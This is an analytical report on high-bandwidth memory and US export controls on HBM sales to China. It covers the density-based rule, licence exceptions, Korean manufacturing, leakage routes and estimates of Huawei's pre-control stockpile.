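# Separate supply chains for restricted markets: high-bandwidth memory, export controls and leakage to China

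## High-bandwidth memory, export controls and separate supply chains

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside a processor so that data moves between the two very fast. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the ordinary working memory of phones, laptops and servers. AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, each carry several HBM stacks, which account for about half of the accelerator's manufacturing cost. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM.

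Since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, as it had already done with the most capable accelerators. Companies still sell the same goods almost everywhere else, so they have to keep the two markets apart. This is called market segmentation, which means keeping the products, plants, customers or routes for one market separate from those for another. A restricted market is a place or group of buyers to which firms may not freely sell certain goods, here mainly mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Some controlled goods reach restricted markets anyway, which is called leakage, whatever the route.

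### How HBM works

For decades, processors have gained speed faster than the memory that supplies them. William Wulf and Sally McKee called this gap the "memory wall" in 1994, and it has grown since. In a 2026 talk that the newsletter Fireside Alpha wrote up, Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron said that computing speed grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, only doubles. Greenberg (2025) gives a similar figure for computing, 2.7 times. At Sreeramaneni's rates, the ratio of computing speed to HBM bandwidth grows by half every two years and more than triples in six.

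Conventional DRAM sits on separate chips and connects to the processor through the circuit board, over fairly narrow channels. To make HBM, a manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through each DRAM die (a single piece of silicon circuitry) and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry power and signals between layers. Each stack has eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles the exchange with the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) counts more than a thousand wires between an HBM3E stack and the processor. A circuit board cannot hold wires that dense, so the stack and processor sit together on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The stacks also have to sit right against the processor's edge. Other connections take up two of its four edges, so manufacturers stack dies vertically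 to fit more memory along the remaining two.

HBM is fast because it has many wires, each carrying data at an ordinary rate. For HBM4, the newest generation, the standards body JEDEC specifies 2,048 data lines per stack at up to 8 gigabits per second each, or about 2 terabytes per second in total. The standard allows up to sixteen layers and 64 gigabytes per stack. Greenberg dates the standards for HBM, HBM2, HBM3 and HBM4 to 2013, 2016, 2022 and 2025; HBM2E and HBM3E are faster versions that makers sold in between. Samsung (2026) announced in February that it had begun mass production of HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second per line, well above the standard. At that rate, one stack delivers roughly 3 terabytes per second, about as much as all the memory on an H100 combined.

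A language model writes text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads all of the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from HBM, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads about 3 terabytes per second, so one pass through the full memory takes about 27 milliseconds, and a faster processor would not shorten it. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives a speed of 25 gigabytes per second for traditional DRAM. At that rate the same pass would take more than three seconds, and the arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of it. An operator can serve many users in one pass, which shares the reading time among them, but each conversation adds its own record for the accelerator to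 read. Patel and colleagues conclude that memory, rather than computing, limits the speed of most work of this kind.

Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* expresses doubt that any company buying them on a large scale could tolerate processors sitting idle 90 per cent of the time.

### From memory plant to data centre

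AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on gaps in the US rules, estimates that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron accounted for 97 per cent of HBM wafer production early in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of the year at 50 per cent, Samsung's at 33 and Micron's at 18. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from Korean export statistics by province. The leading Chinese DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was manufacturing HBM2 early in 2026 and developing HBM3.

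Newcomers have trouble catching up partly because every bond in a stack can fail. Under the simple formula used by Patel and colleagues, a 99 per cent success rate at each layer leaves about 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks usable and about 89 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Real losses are higher because small misalignments add up. The vias also take up space, and SK Hynix's HBM3 holds little more than half as much data per square millimetre as one of its ordinary DRAM chips.

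Samsung packages its HBM stacks in South Chungcheong province, south of Seoul, while SK Hynix works from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. A stack leaves Korea as a component about the size of a fingernail and goes to a packaging firm, which joins it to a processor. Kwon reports that 22 per cent of Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia. But the chief firm for this work is TSMC in Taiwan, which in December 2024 had about 90 per cent of world capacity for the leading method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*. TSMC often makes the processor too. It mounts the processor and stacks on the interposer to make an accelerator, which belongs to its designer, such as Nvidia or AMD. Some large customers, including Amazon, buy the HBM directly from the memory maker.

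A server maker then fits the accelerators onto boards, adds ordinary processors, networking, power and cooling, and sells the server to a buyer such as a cloud company or distributor. The servers end up in data centres, the largest of which could hold 100,000 accelerators by late 2024. Ownership changes at most of these steps, and a firm generally knows its own customer better than its customer's customer. Samsung, for example, cannot directly see which data centre its memory stacks end up in.

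A government can restrict HBM as a separate product only until the packaging step, after which the memory ships as part of another product.

### The rules and their dates

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It applies a "presumption of denial" to HBM bound for Chinese companies, meaning it normally refuses a licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. It covers the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in Korea because they use American machines. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses.

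The first of the current controls, dated 7 October 2022, covered advanced accelerators, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the technical limits, which Nvidia had met with modified chips for Chinese customers, and extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries to keep goods from reaching China through them. Neither rule restricted HBM sales to China as a whole, and Chinese firms went on buying it in volume. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) imposed that restriction. It took effect on 2 December 2024, though companies had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. The rule set a limit on a stack's data rate relative to its area, which every stack then in production exceeded.

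The 2024 rule applies to HBM sold on its own. Once a packager has built the stack into an accelerator, only the accelerator's own classification counts, because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged the existing controls on accelerators sufficient at that point. A stack under a near-total ban can therefore be exported lawfully once it is packaged with a processor too weak to be controlled.

### Four ways to keep markets apart

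A company can separate its markets by product, selling a weaker version where the rules forbid the full one, but this works only until the rules tighten. Nvidia's H800, for example, was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to stay under the 2022 limit. BIS put it on the controlled list a year later.

Separation by plant assigns different factories to different markets, or allows equipment into a factory that makes older chips but not into one that makes advanced chips. This approach depends heavily on what counts as a factory. CSIS describes two plants of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, one licensed to receive equipment for older chips and the other making advanced ones. An automated bridge carried wafers between them, so they were physically one cleanroom. In its 2024 rule, BIS made such a connection a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

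Separation by customer depends on who the buyer is and who owns it. Under the 2024 rule, a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam may not buy advanced HBM, while an American company can expect to get a licence for its plant in China. The seller therefore has to know the buyer's parent company, but ownership of Chinese companies is often hard for outsiders to trace.

Separating markets by place of sale is the simplest method to administer, because shipping documents list the destination. It is also easy to evade, because buyers can reship goods from the declared address. Firms and officials therefore combine the four methods, and a sale to a permitted destination may still be blocked because of who owns the buyer.

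Supply chains are also being separated to keep Chinese memory out of goods for the United States. AI Frontiers reported that in early 2026 CXMT was on a list that bars the US Department of War from doing business with it. The issue has become more pressing as CXMT has grown. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 per cent a year later, according to Counterpoint Research. A server maker with both Chinese and US government customers has to know where its memory came from as well as where its machines are going. There is pressure to separate from the Chinese side too. When the 2024 rule came out, several Chinese industry groups warned domestic firms that American chips were unreliable.

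### How goods leak, and why

Smuggling is the most straightforward kind of leakage. It usually works by diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or place other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. Investigative reports summarised by CSIS describe orders above $100 million, some of them for entire servers. Inspection and prosecution are the obvious responses.

Unlike smuggling, a legal gap lets a seller follow the wording of the rule and still deliver the restricted goods, so the rule has to be redrafted because more prosecutors would not close the gap. After the HBM control took effect, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove them. AI Frontiers treats this as a loophole but also calls for BIS to investigate whether the firms knowingly broke the law, so the line between a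 legal gap and smuggling is not always clear.

Huawei and other Chinese buyers acquired millions of stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the relevant export controls took effect. These purchases were lawful, so CSIS's history of the controls is misleading when it classes stockpiling as illegal evasion. Inspectors cannot recover the stacks, and the only defence against stockpiling is to shorten the time between the first hint of a control and the date it takes effect.

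Price is behind most of this. When a control cuts supply to one market, buyers there compete for whatever gets in, and the price rises above the price elsewhere. Suppose a trader can buy a stack for *P* in the open market and sell it for *R* in the restricted one. Moving and hiding it costs *c*, officials catch the shipment with probability *q*, and the trader then loses *L*. Leaving aside the trader's attitude to risk, the shipment pays when

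*R* − *P* > *c* + *qL*.

Enforcement raises *q* and *L*, but effective controls also raise *R*, because the next shipment becomes more rewarding when fewer goods get through. This effect should be strong for HBM. A Chinese chip designer with finished processors but no memory has no accelerators to sell, so it has reason to pay far more than the open-market price for HBM. AI Frontiers also judges the incentive to smuggle foreign stacks to be high, because they perform far better than Chinese ones and exist in much greater numbers. Governments can lower *R* by allowing some legal supply, and the Trump administration's decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 accelerator should have this effect. But legal sales also give China some of the computing capacity that the controls are meant to withhold.

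Companies do most of the daily work of keeping markets apart. A memory maker has to classify each stack, check the buyer and identify the controlled item on the commercial invoice. Packagers build the stacks into larger products, after which they are no longer separate goods, so packagers' records of what came in and what went out matter a great deal. For certain packaging sites in China, the 2024 rule waives the licence only if the US or allied company that sends the HBM tracks what goes in and what comes back, and resolves any discrepancy or reports it to BIS. Server makers see the order for the finished machine and the address on it.

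BIS officials write the limits, decide on licences, publish warning signs for exporters and check on goods abroad. According to CSIS, the bureau has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends on the compliance departments of the firms it regulates. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had used networks of shell companies to deceive those departments. In early 2026 the administration was asking Congress for $303 million for the bureau, a 60 per cent increase.

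## Deciding which memory is restricted

An exporter checking whether a stack needs a licence starts with the Commerce Control List, in which BIS describes controlled goods in technical terms and gives each description a code. Accelerators and their memory share the code 3A090. Paragraphs a and b describe processors, and paragraph c, which BIS added in December 2024, describes high-bandwidth memory. Exporters normally classify their own goods and are liable for mistakes.

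Paragraph c covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Memory bandwidth density is a stack's data rate divided by the area of its package, or by the area of the stack if it has no package. The paragraph applies whether or not the memory follows JEDEC's standards, so a maker cannot avoid the control by selling a near copy under another name. A stack permanently fixed to a logic chip that serves as its control interface also counts as memory. A stack's base die is normally such a chip, so without this clause a seller could describe almost any stack as a combination of memory and processor.

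The Bureau of Industry and Security limited density, meaning speed divided by area, because a limit on speed alone would have been easy to get around. If the rule had covered only stacks faster than 500 gigabytes per second, a maker could have offered stacks half as large and half as fast, and a chip designer could have fitted twice as many into the same space for little extra money. The density limit removes that option and also excludes ordinary DRAM, which is far slower for its size.

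According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a stack in the category needs a licence if it is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), a group that includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. Stacks going elsewhere generally don't need a licence unless the buyer has a Chinese parent company.

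The licence requirement for processors covers more countries than the one for HBM. In November 2026 BIS extended the processor requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Whether the extension covers memory matters because Malaysia takes a large share of Korea's HBM exports. BIS made the change in a paragraph of the regulations from which the 2024 rule had excluded HBM. Unless the new wording drops that exclusion, an HBM stack shipped to a Malaysian packaging plant still needs no licence, while an advanced accelerator entering Malaysia usually does.

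The rest of the November rule also seems to leave memory alone. According to its summary, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), makes four changes: a control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, the requirement for the five countries, tighter presumptions for chip plants and packagers, and the formal repeal of a 2025 rule that BIS had never enforced. None alters the density limits, and Morrison Foerster notes that the data-centre control explicitly excludes 3A090.c. Exporters should still work from the current text and not a saved copy, because BIS had to correct the licence requirement for 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) less than a month after revising it.

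### Working out the density

All generations from HBM2 to HBM3E have 1,024 data lines per stack. Multiplying the lines by the rate of each, in gigabits per second, and dividing by eight gives the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second:

density = (1,024 × rate per line ÷ 8) ÷ area.

An HBM3 stack running at 6.4 gigabits per second per line delivers 819 gigabytes per second. Dividing that by its footprint of about 121 square millimetres gives a density of 6.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than three times the limit. The table repeats the calculation with typical speeds and approximate footprints for each generation. The last column shows the footprint at which a stack's density would fall to 3.3, the ceiling for a licence exception that BIS created alongside the control.

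| Generation | Gigabits per second per line | Gigabytes per second per stack | Approximate area (mm²) | Density | Area at which density equals 3.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2.0 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 78 |
| HBM2, faster version | 2.4 | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | 93 |
| HBM2E | 3.2 | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | 124 |
| HBM3 | 6.4 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 248 |
| HBM3E | 9.2 | 1,178 | 121 | 9.7 | 357 |

Every generation is above 2, and only HBM2 at its ordinary speed comes in under 3.3.

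BIS did not publish the areas behind its limits, and The Next Platform complained at the time, in *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, that nobody outside the agency knew which figures to use. The missing figures hardly matter for the newer generations, because an HBM3 stack would need twice its real footprint to qualify for the exception, and an HBM4 stack at the standard 2 terabytes per second would need about 620 square millimetres.

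The exact area matters a lot for the faster HBM2, because the stack is just over the ceiling at 92 square millimetres and would be just under it at 94. The result could depend on whether the exporter measures to the edge of the silicon or of the material moulded around it, and on which speed the exporter uses. For processors, the regulations direct exporters to use the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, but the note on memory has no such instruction. A company with a product this close to the ceiling would do better to ask BIS for an official classification.

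A maker could also slow down a newer stack. By the same arithmetic, an HBM3 stack limited to about 3.1 gigabits per second per line, less than half its normal speed, would fall below 3.3. To fall outside 3A090.c altogether, it would have to run at about 1.9 gigabits per second per line, slower than the HBM2 in the table.

### The licence exception for older stacks

A density below 3.3 is only one of the conditions for shipping HBM to China without a licence, so The Next Platform oversimplified when it described 3.3 as the figure that exports have to stay below. The other conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, and most concern the people and places that handle the stack.

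A Korean maker might receive an order for 10,000 HBM2 stacks to be packaged in China. To qualify, the exporter must be headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a set of close partners that includes South Korea, and its ultimate parent must not be in Macau or an embargoed country. The buyer must be the company that designed the finished chip, and it must buy directly rather than through a distributor. BIS explained in the 2024 rule that diversion is a greater concern when goods pass through distributors, and that direct purchase forces the exporter to know who the designer is. A Chinese designer can qualify unless another control, such as the Entity List, bars it from receiving the stacks.

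The stacks must then go straight to the packaging site. The only intermediaries allowed are those the site has hired for freight or customs work. A site in China that also produces advanced chips is ineligible.

The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is headquartered in the United States or a partner country (Taiwan counts here, through a separate group called A:6), the site confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the named designer. Any other site, including a Chinese-owned one, must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside and compares the number with what it shipped before forwarding the chips to the buyer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice on the customs code for these shipments, the return trip is meant to confirm that no stacks went to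 unauthorised users.

If more than 1 per cent of the stacks are missing, in this case more than 100, the exporter has to resolve the discrepancy before it forwards the chips or ships more HBM to that designer or site. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the shortfall, giving the quantities, the names and what it has done. Some tolerance is reasonable because packagers ruin some stacks, but a site that lost just under 1 per cent of every order would never trigger a report. BIS expected about ten reports a year.

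The finished chip must also fall below the limits on processors. The exception therefore covers old memory going into chips too weak to need much control, and it is of little use to anyone building a competitive AI accelerator. BIS said its aim was to avoid delaying American and allied companies whose work raised no security concern.

A separate temporary licence provides one way round the limit on the finished chip. It lets companies without a Chinese parent send HBM to plants in China for assembly, testing and similar work, provided that any resulting controlled chip goes to users outside the restricted destinations. Under the exception, American, allied and Taiwanese packaging sites can build HBM2 into a controlled processor if this temporary licence covers the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026, to give companies time to adjust.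 Unless BIS extends or replaces it, companies still relying on it after that date will need another authorisation.

### Stacks made in South Korea

US export rules mostly apply to goods that are in the United States, come from there or contain enough controlled American parts. A stack that SK Hynix makes in Korea and sells to a customer in China may meet none of these tests. BIS regulates it through the version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing goods.

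The rule applies to a stack that fits 3A090.c if the stack is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is a product of such technology. One American etching machine on the production line is enough, and so is a machine built elsewhere from controlled American designs.

Every large memory plant probably fits that description. In the 2024 rule, BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common that it could presume any integrated circuit had passed through at least one. It reached this conclusion for a related rule on chipmaking equipment, but memory makers use the same machines.

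The rule still applies to a stack after its first sale. A packaging firm in Malaysia that resells a loose Korean stack to a buyer in Shenzhen needs an American licence, just as Samsung would to ship it there from Korea. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026, although it repealed most of the 2025 regulation on AI exports.

South Korea also has its own controls. Its Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get permission to ship listed strategic goods. A separate law on industrial technology requires companies to notify the government or get its approval before transferring designated "national core technology" abroad, including some of the know-how for making DRAM. That law mainly protects the ability to make memory, and a finished stack reveals little about how to make one.

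Korean controls cannot take the place of the American licence for HBM. For some chipmaking equipment, BIS does not require a US licence if the exporter's own country has put the same item on its control list and reviews applications in the same way. The 2024 rule has no such provision for memory. If the Korean government copied the American limit exactly, Samsung and SK Hynix would have to apply for two licences.

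### Memory already joined to a processor

The exemption for memory built into an accelerator applies only if the combined chip's main function is processing. It follows an older principle in the regulations that a part built into a machine takes the machine's classification.

BIS wanted to slow production of Chinese accelerators, which depended on imported HBM. A loose stack can go into a Huawei accelerator, whereas a stack already built into an Nvidia accelerator adds to China's computing capacity only through that accelerator, which BIS controls separately. Extending the memory rule to finished chips would also have caught many harmless products. BIS acknowledged that some HBM ends up in consumer electronics unrelated to advanced AI.

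Because of the exemption, a Chinese company may be able to buy the HBM3E in Nvidia's H200 accelerator as part of the H200, even though it can expect a refusal if it applies for the stacks alone. The memory's density is about three times the ceiling for the licence exception, but in January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

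This arrangement makes sense only if the memory stays attached to the processor. The 2024 rule restricts a stack that is "permanently affixed" to its control chip. It does not restrict a stack attached to a processor, but it leaves out the word "permanently" there. An exporter could therefore argue that a weak joint to a cheap processor was enough to avoid the restriction, and the Taiwanese companies that reportedly sold removable Samsung stacks relied on this.

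### Gaps in the equipment controls

Restricting imported stacks achieves less if Chinese firms can make good ones, so BIS tightened its controls on manufacturing equipment in the same rule. Two of the tools it listed are used to make the vertical connections in a stack. One etches the holes, and the control covers machines that cut them at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2 per cent across the wafer. The other thins the back of the wafer to expose the buried ends of the connections.

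BIS also changed its test for which DRAM plants count as advanced and therefore face restrictions on what they can buy. The old test was based only on how finely the maker printed its circuits, so a company could fit in much more memory by stacking dies or redesigning the cells without its plant counting as advanced. The new test is based on cell size and the amount of data stored per square millimetre, including data in stacked dies.

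These controls extend to foreign-made equipment, but BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have the most important toolmakers outside the United States. It did so because these governments belong to international export control groups and have the authority to control the equipment themselves. Whether a Chinese memory plant can buy a Japanese etching machine therefore depends largely on Japan's rules and how strictly Japan applies them. South Korea is not among the 33, so a Korean toolmaker may need an American licence for a sale that a Japanese competitor could make without one.

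The controls also leave a gap in equipment for hybrid bonding. Most HBM makers connect the dies in a stack with tiny solder bumps. Hybrid bonding instead presses copper pads directly together, which makes the stack thinner and leaves room for more connections. The industry expects to need it as stacks grow taller. The equipment controls that BIS added in 2024 cover etching, deposition, lithography, implantation, annealing, cleaning and inspection, but not die bonding. The summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention it either. An American bonding machine could still need a licence if the seller knew it was going to an advanced plant in China. But Besi, a leading supplier, is Dutch, so closing the gap would probably require the Dutch government to act as well.

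CXMT, the Chinese company closest to producing competitive HBM, was not on the Entity List in early 2026. This mattered for equipment because BIS had put some less specialised tools in a category that requires a licence only if the buyer is listed with a particular footnote. These tools include machines that etch the deep, narrow holes for DRAM's capacitors, and a company like CXMT needs many of them. American suppliers would still face the restrictions on advanced plants. A foreign supplier might face no US rule, because the version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule that covers most of these tools applies only to companies with that footnote.

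The political fight over CXMT in the second half of 2026 was mostly about measures other than the Entity List. The Defense Department put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, and CXMT then went to court (Evertiq, *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation*, 2026). That list does not by itself create an export licence requirement. In November Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on CXMT in the American market (Seyfferth, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, 2026). Neither the lawsuit nor Cotton's demand settles whether BIS had added CXMT to the Entity List by December, so a company about to ship equipment to CXMT has to check the Entity List itself.

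## Bringing a control into force before buyers stockpile

A density limit does not affect stacks that reach China before it takes effect. BIS set both the limit and its start date, 31 December 2024. By the most widely quoted estimate, Chinese buyers imported more HBM in the months before that date than Huawei used in all of 2025.

### The calendar of 2024

The first buyer to react, CXMT, reportedly began acquiring equipment for HBM in February 2024 without any official signal, soon after American commentators had named it as a logical next target, according to CSIS. In March American officials pressed South Korea to restrict equipment and know-how for advanced chips, including DRAM finer than 18 nanometres, and Fortune (2024) reported the talks at the start of April. In June Washington asked the Netherlands and Japan to hold back tools that Chinese firms needed for HBM, according to The Asia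 Business Daily's *China AI Chip Development Completely Blocked*.

Buyers of finished stacks got their own warning on 31 July from Bloomberg's *U.S. Weighs Restrictions on China’s Access To AI Memory Chips* (2024). Bloomberg's sources said the measure would cover HBM2 and everything newer, Washington might reach the Korean makers through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and the announcement could come in late August. They were broadly right except about the date, which slipped by three months. CSIS, citing Reuters, puts the start of massive stockpiling no later than early August. On 10 September Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, publicly urged Korean makers to keep their HBM for allies, according to Asia News Network's *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs* (2024).

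AI Frontiers counts nine months of signals before the announcement, which fits if the count starts with the March talks. But those talks dealt with equipment and technology, so a company that wanted to buy stacks would have learned little from them. The clear public warning for stacks came four months before the announcement.

The formal notice period came on top of that. BIS filed the rule on 2 December and made some parts binding the same day, but gave companies 29 days to comply with the HBM control. Shipments already on their way to a port on 6 January 2025 could also go ahead if they were complete by 3 February, so the last lawful stacks could arrive as late as nine weeks after the announcement. The shipping allowance did not apply to the 16 organisations under the strictest Entity List terms, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's slide deck for exporters, *Advanced Computing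 & SME Rule* (2024).

BIS was not legally required to delay the control, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to issue a final rule without advance notice, public comment or a waiting period. It still invited comments after issuing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later moved the comment deadline from 31 January to 14 March, ten weeks after the HBM control became binding.

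### Where the 13 million comes from

Most accounts of the stockpile say Samsung supplied 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million in the month after it. Both figures trace back to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In April, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, with Samsung as the main supplier. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) broke down the total in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million between the announcement and the compliance date, and the rest came through other suppliers and routes.

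On that breakdown, Samsung shipped 4.4 million stacks before the announcement. AI Frontiers attributes 6 million to Samsung, apparently by subtracting 7 million from 13 million, which would credit the company with 1.6 million stacks that came from elsewhere. The accounts also differ on who holds the memory, which matters because stacks held by Baidu don't add to Huawei's output. The April article attributes all of it to Huawei, the September one to China as a whole, and AI Frontiers to Huawei and Baidu.

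SemiAnalysis credits its charts to its own data, and the freely published parts of the two articles don't show how it calculated 11.4 and 7 million. Later articles repeat the numbers without adding evidence, so 13 million remains one firm's estimate.

The figure of seven million eight-layer stacks can at least be checked for plausibility. That many stacks contain 56 million DRAM dies. At roughly 110 square millimetres each, fewer than 600 dies fit on a standard wafer, so the order would have taken about 100,000 wafers before losses. DRAM takes months to make, and Samsung could not have started that many wafers in December and shipped the stacks by New Year. It must have been selling from stock or finishing work already under way. Consistent with this, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the ChinaTalk podcast on the day of the announcement that there was existing inventory to deal with, and that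 Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E. Schneider transcribed the conversation in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*.

AI Frontiers values the last month's purchases at over $1 billion, or about $150 a stack. The total is large but also plausible. Wang puts the entire world market for HBM at $4 billion in 2023, though it was growing very fast.

### How long the stock lasts

Each Ascend 910C carries eight stacks. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* describes the chip as essentially two older 910Bs in one package with double the memory, so the 910B has four. Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives 1.625 million chips, which is where the 1.6 million quoted by SemiAnalysis and AI Frontiers comes from.

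That figure holds only if every stack ends up in a working accelerator. In estimating what Chinese-made memory could supply, AI Frontiers assumes that 70% of packaged chips work. If the same share applies here and the memory in failed packages can't be reused, the stock is enough for 1.14 million accelerators.

The table shows how many months 13 million stacks would last at four rates of production, with and without those losses.

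| Working 910Cs per year | Stacks per year, no losses | Months of supply, no losses | Months of supply, 30 per cent of packages fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2.4 million | 65 | 46 |
| 600,000 | 4.8 million | 33 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 million | 20 | 14 |
| 5,000,000 | 40 million | 4 | 3 |

The second row is Huawei's reported plan for 2026, which IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) repeats from Bloomberg. The last row is roughly what Patel and colleagues think Huawei could make in 2026 if it had all the memory it wanted.

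In September 2025 they expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Their own production figures seem at first to contradict this. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain between 7.9 and 8.9 million stacks, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. That leaves 4 to 5 million stacks in the stockpile, enough for at least another 500,000 910Cs. With 30 per cent losses, though, the same output would have used 11.2 to 12.7 million stacks, leaving almost none. So the stockpile and the predicted shortage are compatible if Huawei wasted a lot of memory or if other companies held much of the stockpile.

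Bloomberg's sources imply that Huawei used up its stockpiled memory much more slowly. If 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would be double the previous year's output, Huawei made about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the SemiAnalysis figure. At that rate, memory would hardly have been scarce, and something else would have been limiting production.

China's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest, independently of chip counts, that it did not expect its HBM stockpile to last. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported that Huawei was still relying mainly on stockpiled Samsung and SK Hynix memory, so the stock seems to have lasted beyond the end of 2025, when it was forecast to run out. A stockpile can still limit output long before it is empty,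 because a company that expects few further deliveries will ration what it has. Chinese-made HBM offered only partial relief, with SemiAnalysis forecasting about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026.

### The other two stockpiles

Huawei also had a stock of processor dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that it had 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. Those chips would need 11.6 million stacks of memory, which is close to the number Huawei had stockpiled. It is unclear whether Huawei planned this.

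A shorter notice period would not have prevented this second stock. Huawei had been barred from using TSMC since 2020 and got the dies through another company that placed the orders. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calls the quantity strategically significant. But the dies matter less over time. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the supply to run out within nine months, by which time SMIC would have ample capacity to replace them. China had no comparable replacement for Korean memory.

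Patel and colleagues write that CXMT expected to land on the Entity List and bought years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024, though the listing never came. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would have trouble raising output or moving to newer generations. A stockpiled HBM stack goes into one accelerator, but an etching machine can process wafers for years, and Chinese toolmakers can take it apart to learn how it works. In the month before a control takes effect, a dollar spent on tools therefore gets the buyer more than a dollar spent on memory.

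China's stockpile is incomplete. In September 2025 CXMT had not yet installed all the equipment it needed to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and SemiAnalysis thought well-targeted controls could still slow the conversion a great deal. Supplies from allied countries weaken such controls. When the United States tightens its rules on tools, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese firms place rush orders, and Japanese toolmakers charge extra for faster delivery.

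### What hoarding looks like in sales figures

One sign of stockpiling is a buyer taking far more than it uses. Wang reports that China accounted for 20 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, while Chinese accelerators made up about 1 per cent of world HBM consumption. Even if Samsung had only a quarter of the world market, its sales to China would have been 5 per cent of the world total, about five times what Chinese accelerators consumed. The two estimates may measure different things, revenue and memory capacity, but a gap that wide is what stockpiling would produce.

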